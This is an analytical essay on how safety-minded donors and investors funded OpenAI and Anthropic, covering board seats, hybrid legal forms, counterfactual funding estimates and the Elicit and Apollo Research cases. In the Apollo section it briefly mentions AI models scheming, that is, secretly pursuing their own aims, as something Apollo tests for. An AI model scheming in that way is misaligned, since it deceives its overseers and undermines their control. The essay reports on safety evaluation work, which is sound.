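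On 8 September 2021, OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University, was joining the board. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to take his seat. A reader of the timeline disagreed, commenting that the arrangement had covered only three years and that Karnofsky could at most have nominated her. If the reader is right, Open Philanthropy's claim to a seat expired in about March 2020, and Karnofsky stayed on the board for his last year and a half because OpenAI was happy to have him.

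Loeber objects to this kind of influence from the company's point of view. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy had mostly funded. He thought two of six directors should not have such close links to one ideological organisation, because they would probably vote alike. A funder who wants lasting influence over a company might see these links as a success, but for the company they raise the question of whose interests the directors are there to serve.

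A director can also have less influence than the title suggests. Toner stayed on the board until late 2023, when she and other directors briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Hetzner (2024) reports that she later accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. In the same interview, she said that the board had not been told in advance about the release of ChatGPT and had learned of it on Twitter. This is one side of a dispute, but if she is right, the directors had no chance to influence the launch of OpenAI's best-known product.

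In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano, one of the people named in the 2017 disclosure, to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. The appointment probably owes more to this experience than to a grant made nine years earlier, which suggests that safety specialists can reach a company's board without a donor buying them a seat.

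The first two claims in the funders' case are also in some tension. If an AI company can easily raise money elsewhere, it has little need to offer a donor influence. One participant in a forum discussion asked why OpenAI would have given up something as valuable as a board seat if it could have raised the money elsewhere. Moskovitz replied that OpenAI was not giving up much. He wrote that young organisations normally offer seats to their major backers, and that Altman's attitude had been closer to a friendly invitation than a sale.

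His answer removes the contradiction but suggests that the influence was fragile. On this account, OpenAI gave Open Philanthropy a seat because it liked the idea of having Karnofsky around, and the grant gave him no way to insist on anything if OpenAI's leaders stopped listening. Open Philanthropy could have threatened to withhold a later instalment, but this would have had little effect if OpenAI could replace the money.

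### Displacing money that doesn't care

Tallinn began by asking who would own an AI company if he did not. He told Semafor in April 2023 that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*).

His approach works if founders decide how much to raise before they decide whom to raise it from. Suppose they want $100 million and could get it all from venture capitalists. If an altruistic investor provides $30 million instead, the company still has $100 million, but 30% of the new shares go to someone who cares about safety. If the founders take the $30 million in addition to the full $100 million from venture capitalists, the company has $130 million and the altruistic investor hasn't replaced any of the venture capitalists' money.

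Tallinn believes that the money in Anthropic's first round displaced funding from other investors. In a 2025 exchange with a critic, he said the founders could have raised an equivalent sum elsewhere, perhaps at a higher valuation, which would have let them sell fewer shares for the same money. If he is right, they gave up slightly more of the company in order to choose their investors.

Tallinn's explanation is that the founders did not want the profit motive of venture capital to play a big part in their early strategy, though he called this only his own model of how they thought. Venture capital funds invest other people's money and usually have to return it within about ten years, so their managers need companies to grow fast and then be sold or go public. A wealthy individual can wait much longer. Dario Amodei's public welcome to the first investors is consistent with Tallinn's explanation.

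There is a little evidence that Anthropic used this freedom. Tallinn, who was not a neutral source, told Semafor that the company could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had held it back to address safety concerns. Profit-seeking investors might have objected to the delay, but the founders might have waited regardless of who owned the shares.

Patient investors could not shield the company from commercial pressure for long. By April 2023, less than two years after the first round, Google had invested $300 million, more than twice what that whole round had raised. Early investors can spare founders some pressure at first, but once the company needs billions, they cannot provide enough for it to do without other investors.

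Tallinn also tried to gain influence over the company. He wanted someone he trusted on the board, though not himself, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had once led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tallinn had previously served on the board of DeepMind, whose early shareholders lost their vote when Google bought the company.

By 2023 Tallinn thought the attempt to steer AI companies as an investor had not worked. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had recently organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI, and neither Anthropic nor the other AI labs he had funded would sign it. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered it by far the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, and it may have listened to him in private. But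 leading its first funding round had not been enough to get its support for a public request that mattered to him.

He continued to defend investing, on somewhat different grounds. In the 2025 exchange he summed up his policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He said any better policy would have to account for three facts: prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, he gives more when he is richer, and the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly. He did not include influence over the companies, so the remaining argument depends largely on what he does with his returns. He also admitted that the policy would work badly if dangerous AI arrived very soon, because shares in private companies are hard to sell.

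### Investments as endorsements

Even if an investor's money doesn't change a company's budget, other people may take the investment as a sign of approval. Another person Anthropic invited to invest in its first round declined partly for this reason. They did not want to suggest that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that its leaders would be careful enough. They also feared that owning shares would bias what they thought and said about the company, and they suspected that Anthropic had invited people from the AI safety community in order to gain their implicit endorsement.

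Tallinn said the risk of signalling approval had made him hesitate at the time. He agreed that naming investors with shared aims might have helped Anthropic recruit, though he was not sure it had. He had mixed feelings about the company from the start. He told Semafor that a safety-focused lab was welcome, but that creating another competitor was also "proliferation".

Tallinn also granted that the criticism was fair if people should choose policies rather than single acts. Several investors with similar worries might each reason that someone else would write the cheque if they didn't. Each may seem replaceable, but their decisions together may matter a great deal. Some decision theorists would therefore have each investor ask what would happen if everyone who reasons alike did the same thing. He noted that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute followed policies much like his own.

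Karnofsky rejected a similar argument in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that his choice to stay out of the race would have little or no correlation with the choices of most people in AI, because they do not share his worries. This reply works well for the question of whether the whole industry would stop, but it is less convincing for Anthropic's first round, where several investors did share those worries and could have talked to each other. If they had all refused, the founders would have had to turn to ordinary investors, which Tallinn believes they could easily have done, and would have started without the approval of people known for taking the risks seriously.

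Investors may also find it harder to criticise a company once they own part of it. Tallinn is some evidence against this, because he complained publicly about Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter and said he was not sure anyone should be building such systems. But he was already wealthy and did not depend on Anthropic for a job or a grant.

As a partial remedy, Tallinn's critic suggested that investors who think a company could do more harm than good, but expect others to fund it anyway, could publish their concerns before buying any shares. Engineers considering a job there would then know what to watch for, and the public could hold the company's leaders to account. Tallinn replied that he had almost never had such concerns about a start-up outside AI. He did not say whether he would publish his concerns about AI companies.

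## Two views on which the hybrid form is not the problem

The arguments so far assume that it matters whether an AI organisation is a charity, a company or something in between. Two groups of writers think it matters much less, for opposite reasons. One sees a company as just another legal form for doing good and thinks altruists should use it more often. The other thinks that funding a frontier developer does harm even if it is a pure charity.

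### A company as a vehicle for doing good

Carol N and Austin wrote *Don't default to nonprofit* (2026) for people who want to start a project that helps AI go well. They think such founders choose the nonprofit form out of habit, because the founders want to help others and not to get rich. But a company also helps people when it sells them something useful. Carol N and Austin think the main limit on a company is that it gets paid only for benefits it can withhold from people who don't pay, and only by people who can afford them.

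People who hold one of these views expect any organisation's goals to drift towards whatever its funding rewards. That includes charities, which have to please donors. On this view, a founder should ask which source of money would most reliably reward the good they are trying to do.

Their first argument for companies is that they can grow larger than nonprofits by selling shares to fund growth and reinvesting their revenue. In a similar, earlier forum post, *Consider starting a for-profit company instead*, calebp (2025) guessed that a nonprofit becomes extremely difficult to run on more than about $30 million a year. OpenAI received an average of roughly $34 million a year in donations over its first four years, so it was near this limit when it turned to investors.

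Customers also give faster feedback than donors. Carol N and Austin put the gap between a charity's fundraising rounds at three to twelve months, and say grantmakers often have to guess what people in the future would want. A paying customer decides within days or seconds. calebp added that a company whose product nobody wants runs out of money, while a charity can carry on as long as its funders are satisfied. However, this benefit comes more from charging customers than from the legal form. Manifund, the donation platform where Austin works, is a charity that covers most of its costs with a 5% fee on donations.

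Carol N and Austin also want founders not to depend on grantmakers. A few trusted people have decided most AI safety grants, and they doubt that the number of good grantmakers can grow a hundredfold if the money does. They add that companies can attract staff with shares and market pay, and that today's founders could later become donors, as Moskovitz did.

They concede that charities have a tax advantage. A donor who pays tax at 37% can give from income before tax, which makes each dollar go 59% further. They think a 10% better chance of growing tenfold would be worth "way more" than this. But that chance raises the organisation's expected size by 90% (a tenth of the ninefold increase), so the gap is smaller than they suggest. The comparison also treats an organisation's size as a measure of the good it does. They warn against this, and list several ways for a company to make money while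 harming the world, such as selling addictive products or leaving other people to bear the costs.

They concede that little in the law makes a public benefit corporation put public benefit first, though the form helps somewhat to protect the company from investors. They call the form good but "definitely not sufficient". They also think some work suits a charity better, including basic research, advocacy, and services for those who can't pay, and that a watchdog for AI labs probably shouldn't take the labs' money.

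### Replies to the case for companies

Ben Stewart, who works at the grantmaking organisation Longview and was speaking for himself, agreed that founders should consider both forms. But he thought the post understated a basic problem with pursuing profit and impact together. A few companies make most of the profits, and he expects organisations' impact to be very unequal too, though probably less so. An outstanding result in either usually takes obsessive effort, and a founder can have only one top priority.

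Stewart's point holds even if profit and impact tend to go together. Suppose both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. Only about one in eight organisations in the top 1% for profit would also be in the top 1% for impact. Stewart saw little reason to care whether a very profitable company with mediocre impact exists. He thought an organisation that does a lot of good but makes little money might as well have been a charity.

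Stewart's other main reply was that philanthropic money may soon be abundant. Carol N and Austin expect this too, because employees of Anthropic and other AI companies are becoming rich enough to give on a large scale. Stewart argued that more money would make grants larger and faster, so founders would spend less time fundraising. He found it odd to expect a large increase in donations and conclude that founders should look for investors instead.

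Carol N wasn't sure that a lack of money slowed grantmakers down. They may hesitate because they don't want to fund harmful or low-quality projects, and a larger budget would not help with that. Austin complained of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay, and said it had delayed his own projects by weeks or months. Stewart hoped that funders with plenty of money would worry less about who pays for what.

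He also questioned whether venture capital is much more efficient. Using an AI model's estimate, he put venture capital investment at $4–8 million per employee per year, compared with about $5.9 million in grants at Coefficient Giving. On these rough figures, venture capital moves more money mainly because it employs far more people, so philanthropy might be able to grow by hiring.

Stewart's remark about losses applies most directly to AI companies. If a start-up fails, its investors lose no more than they put in, so they can back many risky companies and profit from the few that succeed. An altruistic investor also has to count the harm to everyone else, which has no such limit. Altruists who copied venture capitalists would therefore have the wrong attitude to risk in the cases that could do the most damage.

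Manifund and Lightcone Infrastructure, another nonprofit, draw the opposite conclusion from the expected donations. On the page for their start-up programme, they say that charities can buy services from companies and invest in them, so a large inflow of charitable money creates a market for for-profits. Austin proposed that large foundations should reward results after the fact, while other funders buy shares in new organisations at the start. If a foundation could accurately measure the good an organisation did and pay for it, the organisation's legal form would matter much less. But AI safety is hard to measure, as Austin partly acknowledged, and a company would have a reason to exaggerate its results. Austin also has an interest in the matter, since he helps run the start-up programme, which offers $100,000 in funding.

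Investor pressure also came up in the replies to calebp. A commenter called huw, who had chosen to work at a charity rather than found a company, expected investors to eliminate the good a company did once it was large. huw cited BetterHelp, an online therapy company whose prices had almost doubled in five years, apparently without the extra money reaching its counsellors. calebp thought investors' influence was often overstated and sometimes healthy, since established companies rarely change direction sharply. Another commenter noted that the founders of Google and Meta control most of their companies' votes.

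Anthropic's founders likewise hold most of the general vote. This keeps investors from overruling them, but it helps the mission only while the founders stay committed to it.

### Elicit and Apollo Research

Carol N and Austin cite Elicit and Apollo Research as examples of nonprofits that created companies in order to grow. Elicit makes an AI tool that finds and summarises scientific papers. It began inside Ought, a nonprofit that studied how machine learning could help people reason well. Apollo Research tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour, including scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Neither develops frontier AI models, so they test the idea of a safety company at much lower stakes than OpenAI or Anthropic do.

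Early donors supported Ought with grants. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* lists a grant of $525,000. Its *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists one of about $1.6 million and mentions another made between the two. The table draws on announcements by Ought (2023), Elicit and Apollo Research (2026).

| | Elicit | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | September 2023 | January 2026 |
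| What changed | Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit, a new PBC, and most of its staff moved there | Apollo left the charity that hosted it and became a PBC, which bought intellectual property from the nonprofit |
| Reasons given | To raise money and grow | To meet rising demand for its safety work on a scale it thought hard for a nonprofit |
| Known shareholders | Ought and the investors in a $9 million round led by the venture fund Fifty Years | The investors in a first round of undisclosed size, led by 50Y, as Fifty Years also calls itself |
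| What the nonprofit kept | A stake in Elicit of undisclosed size | The price of the intellectual property and its remaining funds; Apollo mentions no stake |
| What donors kept | No shares through their grants; an indirect interest through Ought's stake | No shares mentioned; some foundations continue to support part of the work |

Neither company has published a full list of who owns its shares. Founders and employees presumably hold some, as in most start-ups.

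When a charity's staff build a company on its work, the company has to pay a fair price for that work. Otherwise insiders could use the sale to get around the non-distribution constraint. Ought left the decision to three directors who had no conflict of interest involving Elicit. They took legal advice and had an independent valuation done. Apollo also used an outside valuation firm, but did not say in its announcement who represented the nonprofit in the sale.

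A fair price for a charity's intellectual property can leave out much of what donors paid for. A young research organisation's value lies largely in what its staff know and how well they work together, and staff can move to the new company without it paying the charity for them. A stake in the company addresses this better than a fixed payment because the charity shares in later success. Ought's board considered the sale prudent on financial grounds alone because of the stake, and said Ought might resume its activities if Elicit returned profits.

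The stake's present value is hard to judge. ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, a summary of the charity's tax filings, lists total assets of $1.96 million in 2024. The stake's recorded value cannot be more than that, but a stake in a private company may be worth much more or less than its recorded value.

Elicit supports the case for companies fairly well. Its first round raised over four times as much as the two grants to Ought whose amounts were published, and Elicit said more than 200,000 researchers were using the tool every month. Users can check whether it finds the right papers, so revenue is a reasonable guide to at least part of its value. But Ought might have raised more in grants if it had stayed a charity, so the comparison does not show how much becoming a company helped.

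Apollo is a harder case because it evaluates the models of frontier AI companies, which is some of the work of a watchdog. Carol N and Austin would rather watchdogs did not take the labs' money, yet they also list Apollo as an example of an organisation that sells safety services. A nonprofit evaluator can charge labs too, so the conflict of interest did not begin with the PBC. However, Apollo now has shareholders who gain if the labs and other customers keep buying.

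Apollo has tried to guard against this by reserving one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. The first was Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. If the board grows to six, it will have two such seats, but mission directors will still hold only a third of the votes, so the other directors can outvote them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can at least choose a majority of the board.

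Apollo Research has continued to publish work on oversight since becoming a PBC. In September 2026 it argued that meaningful outside testing of AI models requires evaluators inside the labs, with as much access as employees. The argument may well be sound, and Apollo's knowledge of the field gives it weight. But as a company that sells evaluations, Apollo could profit if the labs followed this advice, so readers have more reason for caution than they would if it were a charity.

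Founders may also choose a legal form because of the funders available. Luthien, a smaller AI safety nonprofit, became a PBC partly because it had joined a start-up programme that accepted only for-profits. It was also still waiting for tax-deductible status, and found grant cycles too slow. These practical reasons are weak evidence of which form serves its mission better in the long run.

### The objection to funding any frontier developer

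Carol N and Austin think altruists worry too much about companies, while Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, thought they worried too little about what they were funding. He published the essay soon after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit with no investors, so his objection could not depend on the hybrid form.

One possibility Hoffman considered was that OpenAI's research was a step towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In that case, a second leading lab would make a race with DeepMind more likely. DeepMind could stop to check its work before doing something dangerous if it had a comfortable lead, but with a close rival it might skip safety checks for fear that the other lab would get there first. OpenAI also published its results, which could help others who cared less about safety to join the race.

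Hoffman then thought it more likely that the research was not a step towards superintelligence. In that case, he believed, OpenAI would draw attention and money away from groups that worked directly on the problem. Open Philanthropy's grant was larger than its recent grants to four such groups combined, and it would take up some of Karnofsky's time. OpenAI's fame might also lead newcomers to confuse building AI with making it safe. Hoffman liked both safety research and openly shared AI research, but saw no sense in combining them in one organisation.

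Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI but replied for himself, agreed that more labs generally make cooperation harder. But he thought that Hoffman overstated the effect and that a sufficiently well-intentioned lab was nearly as likely to improve cooperation as to harm it. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were in Musk's position and expected Google and DeepMind to act destructively, would leave AI to them and hope for the best. He thought the real disagreement was whether OpenAI would be more committed than its rivals to a good outcome. He conceded that OpenAI was not investing much in alignment at the time.

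Other readers doubted that OpenAI had started a race. Andrew Schreiber gave more weight to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player, which he thought had spurred investment in Asia. Another reader pointed out that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had research groups before OpenAI existed, and suggested that the essay should instead claim that AI research organisations in general make humanity less safe. Stated this way, the objection no longer treats OpenAI as uniquely dangerous, and it does not refer to legal form.

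Sarah Constantin criticized how Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI. She thought funders could find grantees through friends but should then judge them by impersonal criteria. Here Open Philanthropy was buying influence that it would use in private. Unlike Hoffman's complaint, hers would largely disappear if the funder assessed the same grant openly.

In 2025 another critic applied the wider objection to Anthropic, calling its founders "moderate accelerationists". Several of them had worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Four had also co-written a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as their size, training data and computing power increase. The critic thought that publishing the paper had encouraged rivals to build bigger models, and that starting Anthropic had added another competitor. In the critic's view, the founders' later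 safety work could not make up for how much they had sped up the arrival of powerful AI.

The critic said the analysis was deliberately one-sided. The critic accepted that Anthropic's model releases were less reckless than OpenAI's, but still considered them reckless.

Christiano has argued that early scaling also had benefits. If developers had held back while chips kept improving, someone could later have used the spare hardware to scale up AI very suddenly. Looking back, he thought early scaling did reduce this risk, and that this was probably worth more than all the extra work the AI safety community would have done if progress had been slower. The 2025 critic replied that using more chips leads manufacturers to make more, so less hardware would have existed if developers had waited. Karnofsky's argument that other companies would take over the money and staff is another reply, but a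 weaker one for the years when these models were new.

The critic also saw the same pattern at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Founders talk about safety to attract concerned engineers and donors or investors, then come to depend on large technology companies for money and computing power. The three companies' original legal forms cannot explain the pattern, because DeepMind began as an ordinary company, OpenAI as a nonprofit and Anthropic as a PBC. The cost of developing frontier AI may explain it better.

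### What the two views have to deny

Both views conflict with the argument that hybrids attract misplaced trust. Carol N and Austin expect an organisation's goals to follow its funding, so they can't easily deny that a new legal form changes how it behaves. They also accept that PBC status does little to prevent this change. They therefore have to deny that supporters will be fooled, or argue that customers can detect a decline in quality.

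Apollo's case partly supports the first claim. Apollo had told foundations since 2023 that it might become a PBC, so they could decide whether to fund it on that basis. The claim about customers works for Elicit's search tool, but much less well for a frontier developer's safety work, which customers cannot easily inspect.

Hoffman and the 2025 critic have to deny that a donor could remove most of the harm by funding the same research in a different legal form. They can accept that hybrids raise money more easily than charities, as long as they think this adds little to the danger of the research itself. Both also worried about the effects of an altruistic reputation. Hoffman feared that OpenAI would take over the public image of AI safety. The 2025 critic thought that if openly reckless developers had led the same work, people worried about AI would at least have understood their situation.

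They therefore also argue that trust is misplaced, but they attribute that trust to an organization's reputation for caring about safety. A pure nonprofit can have that reputation, as OpenAI did in 2017, so turning a hybrid back into a charity would not answer their objection.

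## Whether the money changed what was built

Hoffman's objection to the 2017 grant and Tallinn's defence of his 2021 investment both depend on the counterfactual effect of the money, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If other funders would have paid just as much just as soon, even a very large grant did little to speed up AI. What would have happened can't be observed, but tax filings, court testimony and the fundraising of similar start-ups give some idea of how easily OpenAI and Anthropic could have replaced the money.

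### OpenAI without the grant

Moskovitz gave his view in a discussion on the EA Forum, after rereading some messages from around 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the money at "effectively 0%". He thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019. He also thought the other early funders might have given more. He hoped that taking part had slowed AI development and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped it up.

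He is surely right that OpenAI would have started without the grant, because it launched in December 2015, 15 months earlier. Few critics dispute this. As another participant replied, they usually imagine an OpenAI that had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors, and so moved more slowly.

A third participant suggested that the $30 million grant could have mattered a great deal, because OpenAI needed impressive results before a company like Microsoft would invest $1 billion, and without the grant it might have run out of money first. Moskovitz asked why OpenAI couldn't have raised a smaller sum at a lower valuation, since it needed only $30 million to replace the grant. He added that the original funders had promised up to $1 billion in donations, which OpenAI should have been able to draw on.

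The participant answered that cutting-edge research is messy, and that money can partly make up for bad luck. When an expensive experiment fails, whether researchers give up on the approach or adjust it and try again may depend on how much money they have left. Moskovitz was not persuaded. He had been on the board of Vicarious, which did only research for most of its life, and had seen it raise money many times with just some smaller results along the way and someone who liked the story.

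### The urn model

To illustrate the argument about luck, the participant compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for an extremely impressive model. The chance of at least one winner in n draws is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The grant pays for 30 more draws. These have a 26% chance of including a winner, but they make a difference only if all the other draws fail. If OpenAI could afford n draws without the grant, the grant therefore raises its chance of success by

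0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.99³⁰)

If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, the grant raises its chance of success by 9.5 percentage points, from 63.4% to 72.9%. If it could already afford 1,000, it was almost certain to succeed anyway, and the grant adds about a thousandth of a percentage point. The participant accepted that the gain would be small if OpenAI had access to far more than $30 million.

The answer also depends on the 1% chance of success on each draw, which was only an illustration. Moskovitz's experience at Vicarious suggests that a modest success might have been enough to attract the next investor, and in the model an easier target means a higher chance on each draw.

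| Chance of success per draw | Gain from the grant if OpenAI could already afford 100 draws | Gain if it could already afford 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 1% | 9.5 points | 0.001 points |
| 5% | 0.5 points | Effectively zero |

At 5% per draw, even a lab with only $100 million hardly needs the grant, so Moskovitz could be wrong about the $1 billion and still be right that the grant made little difference.

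### How much OpenAI actually received

Moskovitz seems to have been wrong about the $1 billion commitment to OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Visibly irritated on stand, Musk defends his financial commitment to OpenAI* (2026) attributes all of it to Musk, while Moskovitz described it as a joint promise by the original funders. OpenAI (2024) said that Musk had suggested announcing the figure, but that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

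The nonprofit's tax filings, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* summarises, show how the money arrived.

| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million |

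Spending fell in 2019 presumably because most of the work moved to the new capped-profit company, which kept separate accounts.

Donations over the four years came to about $130.5 million, or 13% of the pledge. If all of Open Philanthropy's $30 million arrived in that period, everyone else gave about $100.5 million. That amount happens to match almost exactly the case in which OpenAI could already afford 100 draws.

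Money was especially tight at the end of 2018, when the nonprofit's net assets would have covered about two weeks of spending. Without the grant, it would have owed about $18 million more than it owned, assuming it had received two of the three instalments by then and would not have cut its spending or found other money. A $10 million instalment was also more than the $7.9 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2017.

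Testimony in Musk's lawsuit helps explain the shortage. Musk claimed in 2023 that he had given $100 million, but in court he put the figure at $38 million "in strict monetary terms". He gave the money between December 2015 and May 2017, according to PBS News. Altman testified that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped when he did not get his way, The Mendocino Voice reports. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year therefore replaced half of Musk's $20 million a year, which probably made the grant more important than anyone expected in March 2017.

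OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under half, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). The major donors included Good Ventures and Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. Altman was defending OpenAI's decision to turn to investors, so he had a reason to stress how little donors would give, but the tax filings support his figure for 2018.

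If we count only donations, OpenAI was much closer to 100 draws than to 1,000. The model's estimate that the grant raised OpenAI's chance of success by 9.5 points holds only if nobody would have replaced the money. If there was an even chance that someone would have replaced all of it, the expected gain falls to just under 5 points.

Without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have turned to investors. Its founders were already considering a for-profit subsidiary in 2017, the Los Angeles Times reports. Fortune (2024) quotes an email in which Musk told them, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Both facts fit Moskovitz's guess that a shortage of donations would have led OpenAI to create its for-profit arm sooner. The whole grant equalled about seven months of spending at the 2018 rate, so the for-profit arm would probably have come only months earlier.

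It is harder to say whether an earlier for-profit arm would have sped OpenAI up or slowed it down. OpenAI might have raised billions from investors sooner and bought more computing power, or it might have approached investors with weaker results, raised less, and fallen behind. In the first case, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's growth by helping it remain a pure nonprofit for longer, which is one way Moskovitz's hope could have come true.

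Participants in another forum discussion disagreed about how much a small acceleration would matter. One thought the grant would be an excellent trade if it made the AI race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. Another guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus would do good, but was unsure enough that a decent argument could change their mind. Both were using invented numbers, and nobody has measured either effect.

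### Whether Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere

Tallinn made a similar claim about Anthropic's first round. He thought venture capitalists would probably have funded the company from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. His critic came to agree that investors were probably interested enough at the time for Anthropic to raise a few hundred million dollars anyway.

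Cohere, Adept and Inflection, three start-ups with similarly prominent founders, raised money mainly from ordinary investors at around the same time. The amounts for Cohere and Adept come from company announcements, and Inflection's comes from a securities filing.

| Company | Founders | Raised in 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Included former Google researchers | $40 million in September 2021 and $125 million in February 2022 |
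| Adept | Included David Luan, a former vice president of engineering at OpenAI | $65 million in April 2022 |
| Inflection | Included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the investor Reid Hoffman | $225 million in 2022 |

Anthropic's first round of $124 million falls within this range. Its founders included leading contributors to GPT-3, so they had at least as much to show investors as the other teams. The main weakness of the comparison is that Anthropic announced its round in May 2021, before any of the others, and the only other round from that year raised less than a third as much. Inflection also had an advantage in Hoffman, whose venture firm invested in it.

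Anj Midha, an early investor in Anthropic, remembers a much harder search for funding. The page for his 20VC podcast interview, *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), says that 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned the company down. Podcast Digest's automated summary of the interview, *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It*, says that Midha had introduced the founders to these firms and that most of them asked what GPT-3 was. It adds that the founders had hoped for $500 million and settled for about $100 million.

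These details may not be fully reliable. The summary credits both Bankman-Fried and Amazon with helping to close the round, but FTX paid several months after it and Amazon did not invest until 2023. Midha also stands to benefit from a story in which almost everyone else missed a very successful investment.

Still, if the founders approached 22 venture capital firms, they were less reluctant to take venture capital than Tallinn believed. The refusals also make it less likely that Anthropic could have replaced its altruistic investors quickly and at a better valuation, as he suggested it might. They do not prove that he was wrong about the amount, because a company needs only a few investors to agree, and some of the firms might have accepted a smaller round or a lower price.

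FTX's investment in the second round would have been much harder to replace. Its $500 million was more than the combined $455 million that Cohere, Adept and Inflection raised in the rounds in the table. Microsoft had put twice as much into OpenAI in 2019, so a large technology company might have invested instead, probably in return for closer commercial ties. Tallinn's claim was about the first round, and he pointed out that FTX had no part in it. If early money from people close to effective altruism made Anthropic grow faster, FTX's investment probably had the largest effect.

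### Why later rounds are a weaker comparison

Anthropic later raised far larger sums from ordinary investors, but this is weak evidence that it never needed altruistic ones, because investors changed their minds about AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Even then, most traditional venture capital firms are said to have stayed away from Anthropic, which looked unlikely to catch up. Spark Capital led a $450 million round in May 2023, and the partner responsible called the firm's contribution the biggest cheque in its history.

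In January 2026, when the venture firm Sequoia was backing Anthropic, The Next Web (2026) described investors as ready to spend "extraordinary sums" on AI. Investors could by then look at Anthropic's products, customers and revenue, whereas in 2021 they had little to go on except the founders' record.

The early money also helped pay for the staff and models that attracted later investors, so those investors' enthusiasm in 2024 or 2025 does not show that Anthropic would have reached that point without the early money. If Anthropic had started with $40 million, it might have raised just as much later, or it might have had no competitive model to show anyone.

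### Endorsement apart from money

An investment like Tallinn's changes both what a company can spend and what other people think of it. The argument that someone else would have paid addresses only the first effect. An ordinary venture capitalist could have supplied the same money, but not the approval of a well-known donor to AI safety.

Tallinn's critic argued that Anthropic would have found it harder to start without money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, but conceded the point about money after Tallinn replied. The critic also argued that Anthropic might have lost much of its support if people worried about AI had agreed not to back it. The critic admitted that by refusing, those people would have antagonised the founders and given up both their influence over the company and any profits. A participant in the forum discussion of OpenAI likewise named implicit endorsement as the main possible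 harm of the 2017 grant, partly because it encouraged effective altruists to work there. The same participant thought the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, turned down Anthropic's invitation to invest. Besides his worries about approval and bias, he wanted to avoid taking part in something he thought would increase the risk of catastrophe. Tallinn interpreted the refusal as a choice of policy, meant to take account of what similar people would decide. Dai disagreed, because he suspected that one person's choice is linked in this way to hardly anyone else's, given how much people differ in their values, attitudes to risk and beliefs about AI. He relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

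His reasons therefore do not depend on whether Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere. Someone can refuse to support a project they consider dangerous even if they expect it to go ahead without them.

Tallinn shared the worry about signalling approval and had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky at the time. When he later tried to imagine a world in which he had declined to invest, it did not seem obviously better, though he acknowledged that the difference might still emerge. This is a reasonable answer about consequences, but it does not address Dai's objection to taking part.

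Dai's refusal did not stop Anthropic from raising $124 million. It probably did little to warn anyone either, because he seems to have explained it publicly only years later, too late for engineers deciding in 2021 whether to join the company.

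## Effects on recruitment and careers

Anthropic needed people as well as money in 2021, and many of the researchers it wanted had spent years worrying about AI. It could pay them more than most charities could while letting them feel they were still working for the same cause. This may have drawn some of the best staff away from nonprofits, or brought people into AI safety who would otherwise have joined an ordinary technology company. Which effect was larger depends on what the recruits would have done instead.

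### Donated labour

People often accept lower pay to work for a cause they believe in. Economists sometimes describe the difference in pay as a donation of labour. If an accountant could earn $90,000 at a company but earns $70,000 at a charity instead, she in effect donates $20,000 a year to the charity.

Ordinary wage data are a poor guide to how much labour people donate. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, notes that comparisons of pay at nonprofits and companies have had mixed results. Where nonprofits do pay less, it may be because less productive people choose to work there rather than because workers are donating labour.

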